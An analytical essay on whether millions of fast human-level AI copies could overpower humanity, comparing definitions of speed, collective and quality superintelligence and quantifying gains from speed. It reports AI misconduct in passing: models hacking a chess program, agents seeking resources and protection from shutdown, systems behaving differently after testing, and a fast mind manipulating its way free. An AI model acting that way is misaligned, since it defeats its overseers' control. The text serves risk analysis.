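# Speed and Collective Superintelligence versus Quality Superintelligence in the AI Risk Argument

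## The risk argument and the ceiling of human ability

According to the argument for AI catastrophe, people may build artificial intelligence they cannot control, and it could permanently take control of the future from humans, either by killing everyone or by leaving people alive with no real say in what happens. Versions of the argument go back at least twenty years. Many of its proponents have assumed superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. Other writers drop that assumption and ask what millions of AI systems could do if they thought no better than the best human experts but ran many times faster than a human brain. It is not obvious whether such a population would be dangerous enough for the argument to succeed, or whether the argument requires AI that also thinks better than the best humans.

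One detailed statement of the reasoning comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who gives it six premises and a deadline of 2070. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, draws heavily on Carlsmith's report. Without the dates and the details peculiar to each author, the argument runs roughly as follows:

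1. People build capable AI agents, systems that can make long plans and carry them out in the world.
2. Some of those agents have aims that conflict with human interests.
3. Agents with such aims could overpower humanity if they acted together.
4. They would act together.
5. People would not stop them in time.

If all five hold, humanity loses control of its future for good.

The case for premise 1 is mostly commercial. An agent that can run a software project for a month is worth more than a program that answers questions, so companies have every reason to build one. Premise 2 rests on how developers make modern AI. They train it on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the results can surprise them. 80,000 Hours cites a case in which researchers asked models to win at chess and the models hacked the chess program instead of playing. An agent with a long-term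 aim would also have a reason to acquire money, computing power and protection from shutdown, since these help with almost any aim. As for premise 5, a system may behave well in tests but differently afterwards, and companies or governments in a race may release a system despite doubts about it.

People disagree widely about how strong the whole chain of argument is. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Reviewers of his report gave figures from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

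### Two versions of the argument

In the superintelligence version of the argument, AI far exceeds human ability, and premise 3 then needs little further support. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records the usual steps: AI passes human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and so people can neither control it nor bargain with it. Proponents often add that humans control the fate of chimpanzees, apparently because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. The most powerful human actors have also been groups with technology, and a single human without tools or education might fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If humans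 dominate largely because they act in groups, the comparison is already partly about numbers and cooperation.

The capped version keeps the five premises and adds the assumption that no AI is smarter than the best humans. Holden Karnofsky argues this way in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. This version assumes less about how capable AI will become. Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability, or who finds the idea of superintelligence too vague to reason about, can reject the superintelligence version at premise 3. Those objections don't work against the capped version if human-level minds are enough to pose the risk. If AI turns out smarter than the cap allows, the capped argument is no weaker, because greater ability would hardly make a hostile system easier to resist.

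The cap is an assumption for the sake of argument and would be a poor forecast. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that current models already exceed people in many respects, and think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human intelligence.

The capped version of the argument assumes less than the superintelligence version, but it cannot simply borrow that version's premise 3 and has to defend the premise separately. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider the objection that catastrophe requires superintelligence and accept only part of the capped reply. They argue that a system need not beat people at everything to do serious damage, since wide deployment, access to important systems and shared errors can all make a moderately capable AI consequential. But serious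 damage is a weaker claim than permanent loss of control. To support the stronger claim, someone has to describe a credible path from one to the other and explain why safeguards and recovery would fail along it.

"No smarter than the best humans" has at least two meanings. It can set a per-mind ceiling, under which no single AI thinks better than the best people, but nothing limits how fast each one runs or how many there are. It can also set a whole-system ceiling, which limits what all the AIs can achieve together and is a far stronger assumption. If a million AIs working together could never accomplish more than the best humans can, it is hard to see how they would overpower those humans. Under a per-mind ceiling they still might, because large organisations routinely do things that none of their members could do alone.

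Existing definitions do not settle which reading is meant. In Carlsmith's argument, an AI system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. This threshold is well below superintelligence. Carlsmith also allows the system to consist of many smaller interacting systems, so a collection of AIs might meet the definition even if none of them would alone.

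Genewein and colleagues run into the same problem. They allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of AIs working in parallel. To avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, they require the system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They also concede that a system that matched experts across a broad range of tasks but surpassed them in none would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, since no human expert has that range. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms is more useful here because it treats faster, more numerous and better minds separately.

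A guide by 80,000 Hours shows how easily speed and collective superintelligence can be confused with quality superintelligence. 80,000 Hours responds to readers who doubt that AI will ever be smarter than people by listing the advantages of machines, which can absorb more information, run faster, work without tiring, and coordinate with thousands or millions of copies of themselves. It concludes from this that AI could become much better than people at most or all cognitive tasks. That may be right, but a mind that reasons no better than a good human expert could have most of these advantages.

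### Models, instances and copies

An AI's speed and the number of its copies both depend on its being software. Developers train a modern AI system by running a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. The resulting trained model is in practice a very large file. To use it, a computer loads the file and applies it to an input, such as a question or a task. Each running session is called an instance, or copy. Many instances can run from the same file at the same time. They start with identical skills and differ only through what each has since read and done.

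In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between the abstract model, the hardware that runs it, and the thread of memory that holds one conversation together. He argues that users really talk to the thread. This thread, or session, is also the sensible unit for counting workers, because it is what does a piece of work, with its own task and memory.

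Each human expert takes decades to educate, but a developer pays to train an AI only once and can then run more copies for just the cost of the computing power. Genewein and colleagues add that an operator can also copy the AI's memory, so that a thousand instances could start from the same accumulated experience, and can pause an instance and resume it later without loss.

The number of instances depends on hardware. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained it can afterwards run a great many copies. How many is uncertain, because nobody knows how much computing power each AI worker will need. 80,000 Hours considers hundreds of millions of workers possible but calls that figure aggressive, and on more conservative assumptions expects thousands or millions at first. Falling costs should allow larger numbers. Genewein and colleagues conservatively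 estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold every year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Better models may need more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

Speed depends on hardware too. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, notes that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs about two billion cycles, a ratio of about ten million. This ratio doesn't compare thinking speeds, because a model needs an enormous number of chip operations to produce a single word. Estimates based on how fast models process words are much lower. Jacob Steinhardt's forecast *What will GPT2030 look like?* predicts that a 2030 model will process words about five times as fast as a person, with a range from half to twenty times human speed, and that a user willing to pay five times as much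 per unit of computation could raise this to 125 times.

These facts about software also weaken one reason for expecting a ceiling, namely that an AI trained to imitate people might at most equal them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that such an AI could surpass people. It learns from almost everything people have written, so it can plan with broader knowledge than any single person has. It can also use software tools, search through possibilities at a rate no human can match, and act on its plans faster. Human groups coordinate slowly, through speech and writing. The paper even suggests that self-replication alone may be enough to carry an imitative AI past human capabilities. This makes sense only for the system as a whole, since copying a mind does not improve it. So even if imitation did hold each instance to human level,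 that ceiling would apply only to individual minds.

### The example population

The two ceilings are easier to compare using Dario Amodei's widely quoted description of AI that might soon exist. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "powerful AI" that can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, and can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. The computers that trained it can run millions of instances. Each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may slow it down. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues do, and Amodei summarizes all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

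Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. He treats whether it would choose to as the main uncertainty, and rejects the view that AI must inevitably seek power. His conclusion does not carry over directly to the version of the argument that caps each mind at human ability, because the minds he describes are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and more skilled than the most capable humans. To find out what speed and numbers contribute, one has to remove that advantage and keep the rest.

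The example population is one million copies of a mind equal to the best human experts, each running day and night at ten times human speed. Both figures are at the low end of Amodei's description. A year has 8,760 hours, so at ten times human speed each copy does 87,600 hours of human work a year. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, so each copy does about 44 work-years per calendar year, and the whole population does about 44 million. Speed accounts for a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of about 4.4 comes from running around the clock, every day of the year. At 100 times human speed, the upper end of Amodei's range, the same million copies would do about 440 million work-years a year.

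In a similar calculation, Steinhardt forecast 1.8 million years of work, which would take 2.4 months at five times human speed. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, an essay written in response, examines what such a quantity could mean. Genewein and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* sets the bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Fifty thousand experts would put in half a million work-years over that decade, and the example population would put in as many in a little over four days. This compares only the amount of labour. Fifty thousand people with ten years to think and a million copies of one mind with four days could get very different results from the same number of hours.

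## How speed, collective and quality superintelligence are defined

Whether the example population counts as superintelligent depends on the definition. The definitions differ mainly in what a machine has to surpass, which may be a single person, a large team of experts or the whole of humanity.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave one of the earliest definitions of superintelligence in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with individuals, but the machine has to beat the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at writing novels. Good used this definition to argue that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the building of such a machine. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so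 an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good did not ask whether the machine would be better because it thought faster or because it thought differently.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, distinguished speed from quality in a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity". Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one but running much faster. Such a mind could still be hard to control. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose masters thought a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that within a few years of its own time the prisoner would offer advice that happened to set it free. "Strong superhumanity" would require more than speed. Vinge could not say precisely what it would be like, but asked whether a dog's mind, sped up, would ever arrive at a human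 insight. The essay also suggested that a large computer network and its users might together "wake up" as a superhuman entity, which is close to what Bostrom later called collective superintelligence.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest. Chapter 3 divides it into three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on deliberately limiting AI systems, quotes his definitions of all three.

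A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's simplest example, a whole brain emulation, which is a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. Running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain, it would get through a book in seconds and need only an afternoon to produce a doctoral thesis. Running a million times faster, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

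The definition of speed superintelligence doesn't specify how much faster than a human the system must be. Bostrom describes a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is somewhat too long, because a one-metre fall lasts just under half a second, which would seem like about 75 minutes at that speed. For a copy in the example population, running at ten times human speed, the fall would seem to take about four and a half seconds. Running ten times faster would be a huge advantage in office work, but it is modest compared with the speeds Bostrom had in mind.

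A collective superintelligence is a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance "across many very general domains" is vastly better than that of "any current cognitive system". Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication and coordination technology but a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom thinks its civilization would be a collective superintelligence, although nobody on it is any cleverer than people here. A collective can improve by adding members or by organising them better.

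A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even though a person with unlimited time and paper could in principle work through any computation by hand. It need not be better or faster at the things people already do. Bostrom compares humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental capacity with people who lack it, such as those with otherwise normal minds who cannot recognize a simple tune. There may be other capacities that all humans lack, and a quality superintelligence could have some of them. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* notes that an AI with limited hardware might think no faster than a person and still have this kind of superintelligence.

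Bostrom measures speed and quality superintelligence against a human mind, but collective superintelligence against every cognitive system that now exists, including companies, states and the scientific community. If ten times human speed is enough, a single copy from the example population is already a speed superintelligence, even though a university department with 44 full-time staff works as many hours. A collective superintelligence, by contrast, would have to far outperform all of humanity's existing organisations. Knowing only that a system is superintelligent therefore tells us very little about how much it can do.

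It is also not entirely clear which human mind sets the standard. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, and Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* both paraphrase Bostrom as meaning a typical human mind. On that reading, the example population is already some way above the standard, since a typical person can't do what the best experts do. But it would be a stretch to call this quality superintelligence, because the gap Bostrom describes is more like the one between humans and other animals, and a Nobel laureate is nowhere near that far above an average person. A per-mind ceiling at the level of the best humans therefore still rules out quality superintelligence.

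### Objections to the collective yardstick

Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed the chapter in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). Grace compares the forms to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Speed and quality fit this scheme easily. Collective intelligence seemed to Grace a different sort of thing, because combining minds looks like a means of getting faster or better results and may not be a separate way of being intelligent. Bostrom partly anticipates this by arguing that each form could eventually build the others, so they differ in "direct reach" but share an "indirect reach".

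In the discussion below the post, Grace raised a more serious objection. Bostrom ties the collective threshold to performance in the early twenty-first century, and adds that today's humanity might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. The threshold therefore rises as civilization advances, and "superintelligent" means a much higher level of ability for a group than for a single mind. Grace did not see how such a term could be very useful in an argument. If something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one would expect something similar to happen when an organisation reaches that level.

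A participant replied that Bostrom's definitions were only rough, and that his real concern was that people might build something other than humanity that could outperform the entire human race at arbitrary tasks and become invincible. Walmart and South Korea have more general ability than any living person, but neither is likely to become invincibly superior to its rivals. The participant also defended the moving threshold, arguing that an AI built in 2100 that was far smarter than the people of 2014, but stupid compared with the people of 2100, would not be the danger Bostrom had in mind.

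The reply deals with half of the objection. A threshold that moves with time makes sense for the risk argument, because premise 3 is about whether AIs could overpower the people alive at that point, with the tools and institutions those people have. The reply does less to explain why "superintelligence" should set different levels for individuals and groups, and the participant more or less conceded this by treating the definitions as approximate. The argument needs a comparison between the whole AI system and all of humanity, and only the collective definition makes that comparison directly. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of human-level AI, finds the same broader comparison in Bostrom, who counts humanity's combined intellectual capability as part of the standard for machines. Intelligence testing, by contrast, has traditionally measured individuals.

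Grace also argued that organisations have long outperformed individuals without improving themselves explosively, so anyone who expects AI to improve itself this way has to explain the difference. Grace thought such explanations were not hard to find. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists a related question for further research: whether any human organisation has the features that are supposed to lead to an intelligence explosion and a catastrophe.

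### Companies, states and humanity as a whole

Some people say that superintelligences already exist. *How to build a superintelligence* (2018) argues that groups of people qualify, because they reason and can do things well beyond any individual, and that humans have therefore been able to build superintelligences for about 100,000 years. In the essay's view, most have been badly designed because people seldom set out to design them.

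Others find the comparison more worrying. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, describes their reasoning in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* A company can outperform individuals at a range of intellectual tasks, and its goals, such as profit, are not humanity's. That seems to make it a superintelligence with the wrong aims, and some people conclude that companies need much tighter control. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar comparison between AI and capitalism. The blogger Scott Alexander's response, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), accepts that both may pursue one goal relentlessly while ignoring most of what people value, but is largely dismissive of the rest of Chiang's article.

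*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and because a single person does better than they do at some things, such as holding a real-time conversation. By 2014 Bostrom's definition allowed for groups, but it set a threshold too high for any existing group to reach.

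Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest proponents of the AI risk argument, compares corporations with superintelligences in detail in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. How well a company does depends on whether its task can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go against the world champion in 2010, it would probably have played little better than if its strongest player had chosen every move, so the champion would still have won. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large online team that voted on its moves.

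The chess match is weaker evidence than the Go example, since a vote is a crude way to combine thousands of people's analysis, and a better-organised team of the same players might have done better. Arbital's important claim is that deciding a company's strategy seems to be more like playing Go than like designing an aircraft, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. If that is right, adding staff improves a company's products much more than its judgement.

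In an earlier post, "Things That Are Not Superintelligences", Alexander made the related point that no number of chimpanzees, however well organised, could learn to write, and that no team of ordinary eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster. These examples show that some tasks require a minimum quality of mind, and that numbers don't make up for falling below it. They leave open whether overpowering humanity is such a task for minds that start at the level of the best human experts.

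Groups are also weak on speed. A company has no basic speed advantage over its staff, because thinking does not get faster when more people do it. Grace observed that organisations are often slower than their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of Target, an American shop chain, an employee can react as quickly as any other person would. The company used its greater intelligence beforehand to plan the staffing and procedures, perhaps over months or years.

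By Bostrom's definitions, a company is neither a speed superintelligence nor a quality superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* finds that companies come closest to the collective form, but that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups. The same goes for states. Humanity as a whole also fails to qualify, because it is itself a current cognitive system, presumably the most capable one, and so cannot vastly outperform all of them. The same reasoning rules out any collective that exists today, whatever it can do. Compared with one person, though, humanity looks clearly superintelligent at almost everything except tasks that need a quick reply from a single mind.

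These cases are relevant to the example population because it has some of a company's limits but not others. Arbital lists several ways in which a hostile superintelligence could differ from a company. It could think much faster along a single chain of steps and act before people could react. It could add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It could also enlarge a single mind, where a company can only hire more people, and think of strategies that no human has imagined. The example population has the speed and the copies, although perfect cooperation among them is an extra assumption. It does not have the larger mind, so its strategies would be ones that a human expert could have thought of with enough time.

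The example population would also avoid some of the pressures that keep companies in check. A company's directors can go to prison, and its employees would object to a plan that killed them and everyone else. Companies also operate among rivals, governments and customers whose people think at the same speed. AI copies with a shared hostile aim would have no such employees, and their opponents would think ten times more slowly unless they had AI of their own. The fact that companies have not taken over the world is therefore limited evidence about what the example population could do.

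### Google DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues avoid the puzzle about companies by defining superintelligence so that no company qualifies. A superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of experts, a group they compare to a large corporation or an entire specialized research field. They also expect it to finish in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

A definition that requires the AI to outperform groups of humans doesn't need to separate individuals from collectives. The group may use its members in whatever way works best, so the AI has to beat one brilliant person or a large team, whichever suits the problem better.

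The experts in the comparison have only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Genewein and colleagues add this condition because better tools make people more capable, so a comparison with present-day humans would keep shifting. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Fixing the date removes the drift that bothered Grace, but it also makes the bar less informative about danger. People trying to stop a hostile AI would have the tools of their own day, probably including other AI systems, so an AI that could beat the experts of 2010 might not beat people with those newer tools.

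Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system would count as superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it made practically no difference to its performance. They decide against this "human obsolescence" test, partly because it might suggest that people had no role left, even though someone would still have to direct the AI towards results that people find worthwhile.

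Millions of fast copies could meet the group-level bar even if each was only as good as a human expert, because the bar applies to what the whole system achieves and sets no minimum for its members. Genewein and colleagues name large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up existing methods, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI. They also discuss obstacles that could slow each one. They argue that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence and are most confident of this for collectives and organisations of AIs, which is compatible with a ceiling on each individual mind.

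### The example population under each definition

The table uses 30,000 as the figure for "tens of thousands" of experts. Over ten years, they put in 300,000 work-years. The example population puts in about 44 million work-years in one calendar year. The comparison assumes that the work divides well among the copies, and it leaves out any time spent waiting for experiments.

| Definition | What the system has to surpass | Does the example population qualify? |
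|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any person, at every intellectual activity | One copy does not. The population as a whole might at most activities, but probably not at all of them |
| Vinge's weak superhumanity | A human mind, in speed | Yes, though at a far lower speed than in Vinge's prisoner example |
| Vinge's strong superhumanity | A human mind, by more than speed | No |
| Bostrom's speed superintelligence | A human mind, in speed | Yes, if ten times counts as "much faster" |
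| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | Every current cognitive system, humanity included | Unclear |
| Bostrom's quality superintelligence | A human mind, in quality of thinking | No, by assumption |
| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | 30,000 coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Yes in amount of labour, with 44 million work-years against 300,000 |

The margin in the last row is about 147 to one. The population could waste 99% of its effort on duplicated work and poor coordination and still have 440,000 useful work-years left. The population also does well at work that one person has to do step by step. Each copy fits about 44 work-years into its single calendar year, so a chain of reasoning that took an expert the full ten years would take a copy about twelve weeks.

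The definition requires more than labour, however. A million copies all start from the same education and habits, so they lack the variety of 30,000 experts. Experiments would matter even more, because a medical study that has to follow patients for five years fits within the experts' decade but not the copies' year, however quickly they analyse the results. On a problem best left to one brilliant person, a copy would have more time to think than its human rival but no greater ability. The copies would probably meet the definition in mathematics or software, where most of the work is thinking, but might well miss the one-year deadline in medicine.

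Bostrom's collective definition is harder to apply because nobody has measured the performance of humanity as a whole, but research labour allows a rough comparison. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so the example population would supply roughly five times the world's annual research effort, all of it at the level of the best experts. That is far less than MegaEarth's millionfold increase, and the comparison leaves out the thinking that everyone outside research does. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, the ratio would be about fifty to one, and there would be a much stronger case that the population vastly outperforms any existing system at work that divides well.

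All of these results are consistent with the per-mind ceiling, but a ceiling at the same level on the whole system would rule out most of them. The copies could then not outperform 30,000 experts at any task that benefits from teamwork, and almost all of their labour would have to be wasted.

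## What a human-level mind gains from running faster

Running a mind faster gives it more time to think but changes nothing else about it. Each copy in the example population does ten hours of thinking in every hour. In one hour it could read up on an unfamiliar subject, draft a plan, find the mistakes and redraft it, while an equally able human rival was still working on a first draft.

Running faster helps most with serial work. Extra people do little to speed up a long proof if each step depends on the one before. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace points out that a group has to divide its task and spend effort on communication, while a single fast mind doesn't have to do either. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Grace infers that a fast mind can do at least as well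 as a comparable group at almost anything. The possible exception is work that benefits from people with different knowledge, though a fast mind might make up for some of this by trying several approaches in turn.

### Waiting for the world

Most projects involve waiting as well as thinking, and a faster thinker has to wait as long as anyone else. In evnm's *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, a cook spends 15 minutes chopping vegetables and 45 minutes roasting them. Ready-cut vegetables reduce the preparation to one minute, but the meal still takes 46 minutes, only 23% less than before.

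The principle comes from computing. Gene Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping" that had to run in sequence, so adding processors would soon stop helping. Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes out the formula that people now call Amdahl's law. It applies equally well to a fast mind. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time at human speed, and that a share *w* of it goes on waiting for the world. A mind that runs *k* times as fast still waits for *w*, but gets through the remaining thinking in (1 − *w*)/*k*. The project therefore finishes sooner by a factor of

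1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

If 40% of a one-year project is waiting, a mind at human speed spends 146 days waiting and 219 days thinking. A mind running ten times faster needs only 22 days for the thinking and finishes in 168 days, about 2.2 times as fast. Running a hundred times faster than a human would save another 20 days. Even an infinitely fast mind would have to wait the 146 days, so it could finish the project at most 2.5 times as fast.

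| Share of the project spent waiting | Gain at 10 times human speed | Gain at 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Mathematics probably belongs near the top of the table. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up about 90% of the bottleneck in mathematics, and that AI could plausibly speed the field up tenfold. By the formula, tenfold is the upper limit however fast the mind runs, and a mind at ten times human speed would speed the field up about fivefold. Drug trials, which follow patients for years, belong near the bottom. Construction has similar delays, since concrete takes weeks to harden and materials have to arrive by road.

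It is less clear how much speed would help with software development. The post with the cooking example argues that writing code was not the bottleneck in most sizeable projects, so faster coding alone achieves little. But an AI that matched the best experts at everything would also design, test and review software faster. It would still have to wait for long computations and for customers to decide what they wanted.

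The share of research time spent waiting may also be lower for AI than for humans. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays in biology, including legal agreements between universities, approvals for the use of protected genomic data, recruitment, visas, years of training and slow peer review. Copies of a trained expert need no visas or further training, and they could review one another's papers at their own speed. The legal agreements and data approvals would still take months as long as people handled them.

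How much of the work is waiting matters a great deal for AI research, and the people who do that research disagree about it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. They imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times faster than a person, which multiplies the labour by 900. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, and most of them named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. If the 900-fold increase were all speed, those estimates would correspond to waiting shares of about 50% and 5%. The sample is small and was drawn from the interviewers' own networks, but the wide range suggests that even researchers in the field don't know how much of their work is waiting.

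The share of time spent waiting can also fall. Some of the researchers thought that AI workers with plenty of time would choose better experiments, catch subtle bugs before a run and stop unpromising runs early. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and might continue to do so. More thought can sometimes replace observation too, an idea that Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" takes to an extreme. This must have some limit, since thought alone can't reveal a side effect that only shows up in patients.

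Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law because people usually use a faster machine to take on a bigger problem, and rarely to solve the same one sooner. At Sandia National Laboratories, the serial part of three programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, which by Amdahl's law should have limited the gain from 1,024 processors to between about 110 and 200 times. The team enlarged the problems to suit the machine and achieved gains of more than 1,000 times. In the one-year project, a mind at ten times human speed could also keep to the original schedule and do six years of thinking in the 219 days. The gain in work done is then 6.4 times instead of 2.2. The value of that gain depends on how much the extra thought improves the result.

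### Better answers or only earlier ones

Chess provides some of the best measurements of how much extra thinking time helps, because players have fixed amounts of time and their results give a numerical rating. On the Elo scale, which most chess organisations use, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win.

Regan (2018), in *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, used strong chess programs to judge the quality of top players' moves. With about a quarter of the standard thinking time, the players performed 200 to 210 rating points worse on average, or about 100 points for each halving of the time. The loss per halving was smaller nearer the standard time. Regan thought a loss of some 30 points was about right for a 25–30% cut, which works out at roughly 65 points per halving.

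These figures give a rough idea of how much ten times human speed would help. Ten times as long to think is about 3.3 doublings. If each doubling added 65 points, a copy of a grandmaster with ten times as long to think would be about 215 points stronger than the original and would score about 78% against it. The true gain may well be lower, because each doubling seems to add less than the last. Individuals also vary. Regan found no drop for the world champion Magnus Carlsen in the 2018 title tiebreaks, although the margin of error was 190 points either way.

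Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports that in a large study of chess mistakes, the difficulty of the position had the largest effect on error rates, and time pressure had almost none unless a player had less than ten seconds for a move. This finding is easier to reconcile with the result from Regan's method if extra time mostly turns decent moves into slightly better ones. That method would detect such improvements, but a count of errors might miss them.

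Chess programs are easier to test, since the same program can play itself with different amounts of time. In the computer chess forum thread *Doubling of time control*, fastgm did this with Komodo 9.3, playing 3,000 games per comparison. The first doubling of time added 144 points and the eighth added 51. All eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, added 766. By interpolation, the first tenfold increase added about 420 points and the last about 210. In *How much stronger is Komodo now* (2016), Kaufman estimated that a doubling adds about 80 points in fast games and perhaps 40 in slow tournament games.

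Uski's *SMP SF Formula* quotes a test of Stockfish, another program, in which extra time also helped more than extra processor threads. Stockfish gained 218 points when one thread ran for eight times as long, and 179 when eight threads worked together for the normal time.

The best chess programs now seem to gain much less from extra time. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, at 3553 with the shortest of three time limits, 3627 with the middle one and 3665 with the longest, so far as ratings at different time limits can be compared. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, goes further, saying that top programs gain almost nothing from doubled speed. Blass suggests that the gains might return if the rules of chess did not allow draws. Once both sides play well enough to draw nearly every game, extra thinking time can do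 little to improve their results. This limit is partly specific to chess, since medical research and military planning have no obvious equivalent of a forced draw.

Language models level off for a different reason. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) analyses a chart from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a person, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The chart shows how this length grows as more money is spent on the agent's computation, mainly by having it generate more text as it works. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The line for every AI agent on the chart eventually flattens.

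GPT-5, for example, cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The cost of one task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, and that some agents whose lines looked flat may still have been making progress, because they submitted their answers only at the end. The human line is also straight partly because the length of each task is defined as the time humans take to do it.

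If the flattening is real, running one of those agents ten times faster would mostly have produced the same answers sooner. The length of task that agents can manage has grown enormously since GPT-2, but through better models as well as longer reasoning. The flattening does not apply to the example population, because the best human experts can work productively on a hard problem for months. A real AI would have to match that persistence to get the full benefit of thinking ten times faster.

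### How fast current models are

Language models write in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Vercel, a company that sells access to many AI models, lists a median speed of 84 tokens a second, or nearly 3,800 words a minute, for the fast version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. People typically read about 240 words a minute and speak about 150, so the model writes about 16 times faster than a person reads and 25 times faster than a person talks. Ordinary service is slower, and a Build Fast with AI guide to Claude Opus 4.7 gives its standard speed as about 61 tokens a second, or some 2,700 words a minute. Models read even faster than they write, because they can process many words of a document at once but have to write one token after another.

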